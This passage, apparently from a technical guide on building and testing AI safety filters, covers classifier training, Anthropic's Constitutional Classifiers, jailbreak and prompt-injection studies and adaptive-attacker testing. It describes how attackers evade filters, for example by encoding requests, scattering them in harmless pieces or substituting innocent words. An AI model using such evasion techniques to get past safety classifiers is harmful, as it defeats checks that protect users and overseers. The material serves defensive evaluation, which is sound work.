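- It gives no flag rate for permitted prompts. Pictures from harmless captions kept almost the same average quality score, but an average could hide a fair number of unnecessary blurs.
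- Blocking every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity from a set of which the filter had supposedly flagged about 99%. Both figures could be right only if the remaining 1% of prompts produced about a quarter of the nudity.
- According to the printed rule, raising the threshold should flag more prompts, but the reported rates mostly fall as it rises. Either the rule or the meaning of the score is probably the wrong way round.

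### Training data that resists padding

A classifier on pooled embeddings needs padded training examples of both banned and permitted inputs. Rzepka and colleagues suggest training their SVM on queries with added keywords but leave this to future work. Neither SafeGuider nor Disciplined Diffusion tests training on padded examples, so the case for it rests mainly on the geometry and on studies of related classifiers.

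In the boat example, the yacht sentence padded with two paragraphs about garages scored 0.07 and got through because the threshold was 0.18. The permitted inputs scored only −0.20. If the operator adds the padded sentence to the banned examples, training can move the threshold below 0.07 without blocking any of the permitted inputs.

The operator must pad the permitted examples in the same way. If only the yacht sentence gets the garage paragraphs, the first training step gives garages a weight of 0.69 instead of −0.20, so the classifier treats garages as evidence of a boat. Adding the same paragraphs to the permitted example about a walk along the pier brings the weight back to −0.20. Without padded examples of both kinds, a classifier might also learn that long inputs are banned.

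The padding should include both random text and text from permitted topics, at several lengths and in several positions. For a filter like the export-control one, the examples should include off-topic queries with export-control terms in front and genuine questions that contain just as many of those terms. The encoder has to embed each padded text as a whole, because averaging stored embeddings would not capture the position bias of real encoders.

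*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows why the test needs padding and prompts from sources absent from the training set. It evaluates linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the embeddings contained many cues to the source dataset that a classifier could use as shortcuts. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and other standard remedies did not close the gap.

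Padded examples alone may not be enough. *Latent Undertow* (2026) studied classifiers that read a language model's activations at a single token and lose accuracy when the text contains typos. Training on altered text still left a loss of 3.7 points, while reading the activations at a later token left only 0.6. Typos differ from padding, but the result suggests that changing what a classifier reads can help more than changing its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* likewise found that generalising to unfamiliar inputs required both a suitable design and varied training data. Training directly on long inputs gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

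Once an input is long enough, pooling loses information that no training set can recover. Adding six paragraphs about garages to the yacht sentence lowers the boat number in its embedding from 0.6 to 0.10. If the boat numbers of permitted inputs vary by 0.10, the classifier can't pick out the banned one. The operator can then apply the classifier to overlapping windows of the input and use the highest score, in which case the training examples should also be windows.

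## Training a classifier that reads the whole input

A classifier on a pooled embedding can use only the information left after the encoder merges the tokens into one vector. A fine-tuned language model starts from the tokens, and its training adjusts every step between them and its output. It can therefore learn to preserve a short banned passage, the sentence that makes it harmless, or the difference between a dog on a boat and a dog on a pier. Whether it does depends on its training data and on what input the operator gives it.

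### From tokens to a verdict

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a narrower task, in this case giving the right verdict on labelled inputs. One well-documented example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which uses such classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. Its input classifier predicts the next word, which is the task the language model originally trained on. A template explains the policy, includes the whole conversation, and ends partway through a sentence that the verdict would complete. If the model gives the word for "banned" a score of z_b and the word for "permitted" a score of z_p, then, leaving out all other words,

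P(banned) = e^z_b / (e^z_b + e^z_p).

Scores of 2 and −1 give a probability of 95%. The filter blocks the input if the probability reaches the threshold.

Developers can instead add a new output layer that turns the model's last vector into a score. Sharma and colleagues found that the template worked better, especially for inputs. They still used an output layer to check Claude's answers, because it gives a score after every token and lets the filter stop an answer partway through.

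A general-purpose model can also judge inputs from instructions alone, like the language-model judge in LLMail-Inject, but fine-tuning a smaller model may be cheaper and more accurate. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers fine-tuned from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku with three versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with instructions or a few examples. The fine-tuned classifiers caught more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

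The model can represent relations because each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. In "The dog stayed on the pier while we sat on the boat", the vector for "dog" can take in "on the pier", and a later layer can use that to determine whether the sentence breaks the rule. A general-purpose encoder also combines tokens, but it isn't trained to pick out the relations that matter for the policy. Although the fine-tuned model still bases its decision on one final vector, that vector is trained to answer a single question, while a pooled embedding has to serve every possible comparison.

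### How much padding attention can withstand

The layers combine tokens through attention, the same kind of weighting that Latent Guard uses to compare a prompt with an entry. Suppose one attention unit gives a banned token a score of 8 and each of n other tokens a score of 0. The banned token's weight is then

e^8 / (e^8 + n).

| Other tokens | Weight with attention | Weight in a plain average |
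|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 0.001% |

Attention withstands far more padding than averaging does, but it has a limit. Each time the padding grows tenfold, a token's score must be 2.3 points higher to keep the same weight. Padding on a related topic scores higher, so it reduces that weight more. For example, 1,000 padding tokens that each score 2 reduce the token's weight to 29%.

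A real model has many attention units in many layers, so these figures don't predict any particular classifier's recall. But they may explain why the token-reading classifiers in LongGuard missed so much more as more harmless text surrounded the unsafe part. A classifier that reads every token can find a short banned passage in a long document, but it has to be trained to do so.

Rewording seems less of a problem, since the language model tested on CoPro did about as well on synonyms as on explicit wording.

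### Varied and padded training examples

Anthropic's classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list in plain language of banned and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the banned categories include producing and dispersing certain chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and household cleaning products. Sharma and colleagues turn the list into training data in four steps:

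1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. A second model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software and language models translate, paraphrase and restyle the examples, sometimes several times over.
4. The developers add harmless requests and answers from contractors.

For the prototype, they also had a language model invent new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.

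Sharma and colleagues found that recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose with the number of ways they altered the examples, the amount of data and the size of the classifier. This supports training on varied examples, but they warn that weak attack examples can make a classifier worse. They left machine-invented attacks out of their improved classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the banned categories.

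The evidence for training on padded examples is less direct. Sharma and colleagues don't separate the effect of long training examples from that of the other attacks. LongGuard shows how badly classifiers can do on padded inputs, but not whether training on such inputs would fix this. An operator can find out by training one classifier with padded examples and one without, then plotting recall against input length for each. Both banned and permitted examples need padding, as they do for a classifier on embeddings.

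### Matched harmless examples

Harmless examples near the boundary of the policy can improve recall as well as reduce false positives. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the permitted categories, keeping the contractors' harmless examples in both. Including the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40%.

Training a classifier on harmless chemistry questions can help it catch more harmful ones, because the operator can then set a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier gives most harmful chemistry questions a score of 0.8, but also gives 0.85 to some questions about cleaning products. To avoid blocking the cleaning questions, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.85, which lets most of the harmful questions through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the cleaning questions' scores to 0.3, the operator can set the threshold at 0.7 and catch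 most of the harmful ones. Latent Guard likewise needed safe prompts in its training to handle synonyms well.

Sharma and colleagues also divided the examples outside the banned categories into harmless chemistry, harmless material on other subjects, and harmful material on other subjects, such as planning a bank robbery. Leaving out any of these made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks outputs. Without the harmful examples on other subjects, a classifier whose policy covers only chemical weapons might learn to block anything that sounds criminal. They also started from a version of the model without safety training, because a model that has already learned to avoid every discussion of explosives is harder to teach a narrower rule.

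*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose dataset pairs each harmful part of the policy with its own set of harmless examples close to the boundary. Detailed labels record which part each example covers, so the developers can trace a mistake to a gap in the data and write more examples there. The finished classifier returns only a verdict and the most likely broad category. An operator could label examples in the same detail even for a much smaller policy.

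### Red-teaming the first version

Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, or attack it to find its weaknesses, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

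However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Any filter that blocks this much will be hard to get past, so the result doesn't show that a usable filter would hold up as well.

The improved version is more relevant to operators. Of 10,000 machine-generated attacks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The true success rate with the classifiers may be slightly higher than 4.4%, because Sharma and colleagues used their jailbreak data to choose the thresholds.

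Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week attacking the system. For the first five days, nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful approaches included encoding text and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, so rewording could still get past the classifier.

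The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, the trial shows that determined people can still get past a classifier with more than 95% recall on prepared attacks.

### Six filters against ten attacks

Xin, Chen and colleagues make a broader comparison in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026; preprint December 2025). They argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks by testing language models without the filters that usually surround them. They collected 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They then ran ten published attacks on seven language models and tested six filters on the resulting prompts and answers.

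Four of the filters are trained classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard. The fifth is o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. The sixth, GradSafe, examines how a language model's parameters would change if it were trained to comply with the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged before the language model answered. The three attack columns cover only prompts that succeeded against Mistral-7B, a small open model. TAP uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly, DrAttack splits a request into parts, and ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task.

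| Filter | Harmful, unaltered | TAP | DrAttack | ReNeLLM | Harmless, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77 | 71 | 43 | 38 | 5 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 88 | 78 | 88 | 6 |
| InjecGuard | 46 | 27 | 51 | 80 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 98 | 89 | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| o3 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard should not count towards this, because it also flagged every harmless prompt in the test. The conclusion survives because of o3, which caught almost everything in the table at a false positive rate of 14%. Llama Guard is probably the better choice for routine traffic. It missed more of the attacks but had less than half as many false positives, and took 0.028 seconds per sample, compared with 7.22 seconds and about one US cent for o3. (The study's text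 gives these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is more plausible.)

InjecGuard scores low on unaltered requests partly because its developers designed it for a different task, detecting planted instructions. GradSafe relies on prompts having a conventional form, which may be why its recall falls almost to zero on ReNeLLM.

The study's pass rates are hard to interpret because they count every attempt that neither the input check nor the output check flagged, whether or not the language model gave a harmful answer. A refusal that correctly passes the output check therefore raises the pass rate. A few of the printed pass rates are also impossible. For one attack on GPT-4o, the study reports that PromptGuard flagged 99% of the inputs but that 29% of attempts passed both checks.

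The attacks in the main comparison did not target the filters. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues changed TAP to keep revising until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter, while the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter therefore made the attack harder, but protected much less than the main results suggest.

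### Checking outputs as well as inputs

An output check can catch harmful answers to requests that the input check missed. One of the ten attacks hides the request in encoded form inside a programming task. When Xin and colleagues ran it against GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers, while Llama Guard flagged 39% and 85%. The model had to decode the request to answer it, and the answer was often easier to recognise.

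Sharma and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. These succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The 14% rate was low because many participants had changed the questions until they were no longer very harmful.

An output check also has to stop an answer before harmful text reaches the user. In the automated tests of the improved classifiers, about 1.2% of attempts produced harmful information before the filter stopped the answer. During the earlier red-teaming programme, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the text. Testers should therefore check what reaches the user as well as what the classifier flags.

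Checking the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately leaves another gap. Suppose a user of the website that bans boats tells its chatbot to call every boat a sofa, and the chatbot replies that "the sofa for Calais leaves at noon". An output filter given only the reply would classify it as a remark about furniture, but a classifier given the instruction as well could identify the sofa as a ferry.

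*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system. Some attackers scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and had the model reassemble it, which is a form of combination. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the input. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This needed no special training because their ordinary input classifier already worked on complete exchanges.

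The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one checks everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, so its false positives cost computation but don't cause refusals. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

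final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than another fine-tuned classifier's did.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

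| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Compute, relative to the first row | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two fine-tuned classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then fine-tuned classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

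The savings in computation are large and fairly certain, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the protected model, and at one stage the questions and the rewards, so the rows don't come from identical tests.

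Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Red-teamers also initially found none for the version with two fine-tuned classifiers, but experts outside the reward programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, but this compares a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic with the 0.38-point increase in the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is closer to a third. A rate of 0.05% means refusing one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. According to the post, the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

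### Giving the filter the same content as the model

A classifier can't detect anything in text that it doesn't process. Sharma and colleagues found that 1,000 exchanges from Claude's traffic averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. A filter that stopped after 8,192 tokens would miss more than half of an average input. The operator should therefore choose a classifier that can process as much text as the protected model, or divide longer inputs into windows. The truncation test for encoders also works for classifiers, using the classifier's score in place of the embedding.

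The classifier also needs the rest of the model's context, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier messages, retrieved documents and the results of any tools. Sharma and colleagues' template has the classifier assess the whole conversation and interpret it in light of the system prompt. If an earlier message establishes that "sofa" means "ferry", for example, the classifier needs that message to understand later ones.

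A probe on the protected model avoids some of these mismatches because it uses numbers the model has already computed from its full context. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model through another company's service usually can't add one.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that text a guard cannot recognize as meaningful can still make an embedding-based retriever return the material that a banned query would have found. An operator whose product retrieves documents or pictures should therefore check the retrieved results as well as the query.

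### Over-blocking and unfamiliar inputs

A chemical weapons filter with a low average refusal rate could still regularly block harmless requests from particular users, such as research chemists. The improved classifiers of 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but they blocked 3.4% of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations that Claude itself had answered. On chemistry exam questions, the false positive rate was 1.5% for MMLU, a general test, and 26% for GPQA, which is much more advanced.

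Sharma and colleagues think the classifier was not capable enough to interpret the harder questions correctly, and larger classifiers did generally have fewer false positives on them at the same level of robustness. The low-compute probe in the later system also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, although the second stage of the final system can clear them.

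The false positive rate also depends on how broad the policy is. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's wider policy on weapons of mass destruction, the rate on live traffic was about 1.7%. An operator with a different policy should not expect to match the rates Anthropic reports for chemical weapons.

Trained classifiers can still react to individual words. In Xin and colleagues' study, the false positives included a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed in recent decades. Some of the "harmless" labels are debatable, such as the one given to a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely, so a few of these blocks may have been reasonable. The harmless prompts were also deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false positives.

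Unfamiliar encodings are harder to catch because there may be no examples to train a classifier on. On the attack that encodes requests, input recall across the seven models was 1% to 10% for OpenAI's moderation service, 35% to 56% for Llama Guard, and 97% to 99% for o3. The difference may reflect how well each filter can decode the text, or how readily it flags text that looks encoded.

In 2025, Anthropic dealt with coded communication by blocking it altogether. Under its template, the classifier should flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the message, and anything too garbled to understand. This avoids having to decode the text, but it also blocks people who enjoy puzzles or want to invent a language. An operator who adopts the rule should include requests from these people in the permitted test inputs, so that the false positive rate counts the ones that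 are blocked.

Encoding also hurts the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter and disguise text on Claude Opus 4, using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, and more capable models may also lose less accuracy on encoded text.

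## Testing against people who adapt to the filter

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the filter and changes their inputs in response. The filter's recall can be far lower against such an attacker than on a test set written in advance, because the attacker keeps only the inputs that get through.

### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

Suppose the website that bans talk of boats tests its filter on 1,000 rewordings and blocks 950. For visitors who mention boats without thinking about the filter, recall might well be about 95%. But someone determined to advertise a boat only has to find one of the 50 rewordings that got through, and can then post it every day. Recall on that person's posts soon approaches zero.

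*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were filters that classify text. An automated search that received each filter's confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The tasks and attacks varied, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences.

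The pattern also appears when the tasks stay the same. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed to stop up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could see the outcome and revise.

A filter with a high AUC on ordinary inputs can still fail against prompts adapted to evade it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93. The probe blocked 89% of unaltered harmful prompts but none of the 100 that a search had optimised against it, because the search had moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts.

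### What different attacks require

Attack methods differ in what they require, which determines who can use them and what an operator can do to slow them down.

Rewriting text by hand requires only patience. Human attackers, as a group, succeeded in every scenario against a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The contest had more than 500 participants, so the result compares a crowd with one program, but it shows that a filter can withstand automated testing and still fail against people.

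A language model can do the rewriting faster. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers. Attacks written by a genetic search succeeded 3% of the time. Attacks by a language model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search budget. Good results against one kind of attack are therefore weak evidence of how a filter will do against another, even one that needs less searching.

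Other methods query the filter repeatedly and use its responses to guide the next attempt. *SneakyPrompt* (2023), an early automated example, found that every image-generator filter it tested was vulnerable, including the one on OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The last group needs access to the encoder's parameters, which let an attacker calculate how a change to the input would move the embedding. In tests of a semantic cache, *Similarity Is Not Validity* reports that such attacks succeeded 59% of the time without a defence and 8.7% with the proposed one. A search without that access succeeded 26% and 2.5% of the time, but the scoring differed slightly, so the gap is approximate. A large embedding does not help by itself. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) points to earlier attacks on detectors that used thousands of dimensions.

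Operators of embedding-similarity blocklists should usually assume that attackers have this last kind of access. Many blocklists use an encoder that anyone can download or rent, so an attacker can compute similarities without querying the filter. The attacker still has to know or guess the entries, but Rando and colleagues recovered most of the entries on Stable Diffusion's blocklist from the published embeddings.

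The choice of attack also changes the result within a single test. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) ran five attack methods against a keyword filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of prompts that produced a risky picture rose from 2% without an attack to between 10% and 64%, depending on the method. A tester who had tried only the weakest method would have measured less than a sixth of the rate that the strongest one produced.

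### A test protocol for adaptive attackers

The tester should first write down what the attacker knows and how many queries they may make. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have full access to the model, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. They recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system, since a filter that depends on secrecy may fail once its design leaks. The invented results below show the share of the boat website's banned messages that got through in some form.

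| Queries allowed per message | Attacker sees only the verdict | Attacker also sees the score | Attacker has the encoder and the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 62% |
| 100 | 46% | 81% | 90% |

A fixed test would have produced only the 5% at the top left. The full table shows that hiding the score is worthwhile but does nothing against someone who has a copy of the encoder and the list.

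An attack should count as a success only if the input passes the filter and still produces the banned result. On the boat website, a reader who knows the rule must still recognise a boat in the message. If the filter screens input to a language model, the model's answer must contain the banned material. Without the second condition, turning a banned message into a harmless one would count as a success.

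Judging whether an attack succeeded can also introduce errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade 8,003 answers, and it refused to grade 240 of them. A second model judged 167 of these to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences. Where possible, testers should use an outcome that software can check exactly, such as whether an email was sent, and have people review a sample of the outcomes that software can't check this way.

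Every attack result needs a false positive rate measured at the same threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets false positive limits of 5% and 1% and checks whether they hold on realistic traffic, though it tests published attacks rather than adaptive ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) counts 12 studies in its field that give no false positive rate at the threshold they used.

The permitted inputs should include some that a filter could easily mistake for attacks. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested defences on 1,000 general chatbot prompts and 60 legitimate prompts they wrote to resemble attacks. For most of the defences, the share of users who could finish without being blocked differed greatly between the two sets.

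Mixing attack families in one test can hide a complete failure. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It blocked every prompt that carried a computer-optimised string and none of the 100 fluent prompts. On an equal mixture of the two, its recall would be 50%. Testers should therefore report each family separately and keep at least one family out of the training data, the blocklist entries and the choice of thresholds.

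*When Benchmarks Lie* held out whole datasets to test on unfamiliar material, and accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Recall on an unseen family can also stay high. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) leaves out each of four attack families in turn and reports an average recall of 99.98% with no false positives. However, all four families are attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, so they may have much in common. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the training ones. The result is therefore better evidence about other attempts to extract hidden instructions than about different kinds of attack.

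After each repair, the attackers need another turn with at least as many queries as before. They should start from inputs that worked against the old filter, as a real attacker would. Those inputs also make a useful regression test, but blocking them only shows that the repair works on those particular inputs. If nobody gets through, the report should give the number of testers, their access and the hours they spent, because a failed attempt to break the filter doesn't prove that a better attempt would fail.

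### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject, run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, is one of the most detailed public records of people adapting to filters. Participants wrote an email to a simulated user whose AI assistant would read it among other emails. They tried to make the assistant send a specific message that the user had not asked for. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a figure from another email.

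The assistant ran on one of two language models, Phi-3 or GPT-4o mini. Three kinds of filter checked the emails:

- a text classifier from Microsoft
- TaskTracker, which examines how a language model's activations change when it reads the emails
- an LLM judge, a language model with instructions to flag attacks

Some versions of the task instead clearly marked the emails as data, and others used every defence at once. Participants could read about the defences in public documents. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a filter had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message. They did not see the assistant's replies, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

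The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 participants and 370,724 attempts. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025, with another 218 participants and 90,916 attempts. In total, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

The first phase shows why passing the filter should not by itself count as success. About 180,000 attempts went undetected, but only 7,200 of these made the assistant try to send an email, and 3,000 produced the right message. Counting every undetected attempt as a success would have overstated the attackers' success sixtyfold. Among the 183,000 detected attempts, 34,000 triggered an email, or about 19%, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Disguising an attack probably made it less effective, although some undetected attempts may have been harmless probes of the defences.

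After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the filters on all the distinct attacks that had triggered an email, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second.

| Filter | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
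| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifiers' recall was 60% to 68% in the first phase, perhaps because the attacks closely resembled work emails, which are full of legitimate instructions. Updating the classifier raised recall by six or seven points, but the move to second-phase attacks lowered it by about 18. The judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%.

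Despite the 99.4% recall, 32% of the teams that tried got past the judge on the hardest level with GPT-4o mini, compared with 60% for the text classifier and 17% for all the defences together. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 506 attempts against the judge, 159 against TaskTracker and 89 against the text classifier. These averages leave out teams that gave up, so they understate the difficulty.

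For the second phase, the organisers added the conformal blocklist, which they filled with successful attacks from the first phase. No attempt then got past the combined defences on GPT-4o mini, but three teams got past them on Phi-3 at the easier of the two levels.

The contest does not isolate the blocklist's effect, because the organisers also updated the text classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, added warnings to the assistant's instructions and removed special symbols from the emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each change contributed.

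The blocklist and the attempts are public, so someone could count the second-phase attacks that only the blocklist flags. That count would miss attacks that participants abandoned or rewrote because of the blocklist. A cleaner test would randomly assign teams to play with or without it, much as Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players to language models and varied the order of the defences they faced.

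### When layers help

If two filters each miss 10% of banned inputs, together they miss 1% only if their misses are independent. In general, when the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.4 raises the joint rate to 4.6%, and a correlation of 1 makes the second filter useless.

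In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often filters for AI agents missed the same actions, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. The table also includes pairs of filters from LLMail-Inject. For those pairs, we multiplied the filters' miss rates on first-phase attacks to get the joint miss rate expected if their misses were independent.

| Pair of filters | Source | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
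|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | Yang | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an LLM judge | Yang | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 and with Phi-4 | Abdelnabi and colleagues | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 | Abdelnabi and colleagues | 9.5% | 11.0% |

Filters of the same kind tend to miss the same inputs. A blocklist and a classifier that use the same pooled embedding will probably share many misses too, because neither can recover information the encoder has lost. Pairing a blocklist with a model that processes the full input looks more promising, but the operator should directly measure how often both miss the same input.

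A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Yang improved the fixed rules so that their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the improved rules combined with any three of the four judges caught exactly the same attacks as the old rules combined with those judges. The operator should choose a new layer by testing it on attacks the current layers miss.

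Even two filters whose misses are independent give limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of rewordings pass both filters, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each response may need fewer tries, because they can search for inputs that both filters miss instead of choosing rewordings at random.

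Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked stacks of defences to see how well measurements of each defence alone predict the combined result. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded than predicted. False refusals were also higher than predicted, at 83% of harmless prompts instead of 60%. The study used older, weaker language models and an unusual set of defences, so another stack might do better, but the results are a good reason to test the assembled system. Five of the study's seven defences made no clear difference on their own, and the guard model provided nearly all the protection.

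Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary website receives. But each added filter produces more false positives, as each new blocklist entry can.

### Query limits and feedback

Limiting queries slows down attackers who depend on the filter's responses. The teams that beat the text classifier in LLMail-Inject needed 89 attempts on average, so a limit of 50 would have stopped some of them. But the number varied enormously between teams, and many probably succeeded much sooner. Attackers can also get around a limit by opening new accounts or sharing an input that works, and a limit has no effect on searches they run on their own copy of the encoder.

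Tracking flagged prompts across a session can help stop people who keep trying until a prompt gets through. Pfister and colleagues ran Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. They found that ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every filter, because many players had triggered the filters several times before they found a prompt that worked.

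Ending sessions also affects legitimate users. Suppose a user sends 50 permitted prompts and the filter flags each one independently with the same probability. At a false positive rate of 1%, the user has a 1.4% chance of reaching three flags. At 5%, the chance is 46%. In practice, false positives cluster, so someone who writes about naval history could reach three flags in minutes while most users never see one. Sending these sessions to a human reviewer would do less harm than closing the accounts.

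The filter should not show users how close they came to the threshold. Kong's error messages can include the score, which an operator should log but not return to users. A plain refusal still shows attackers that they were blocked, but gives them less to guide the next attempt.

### What to log

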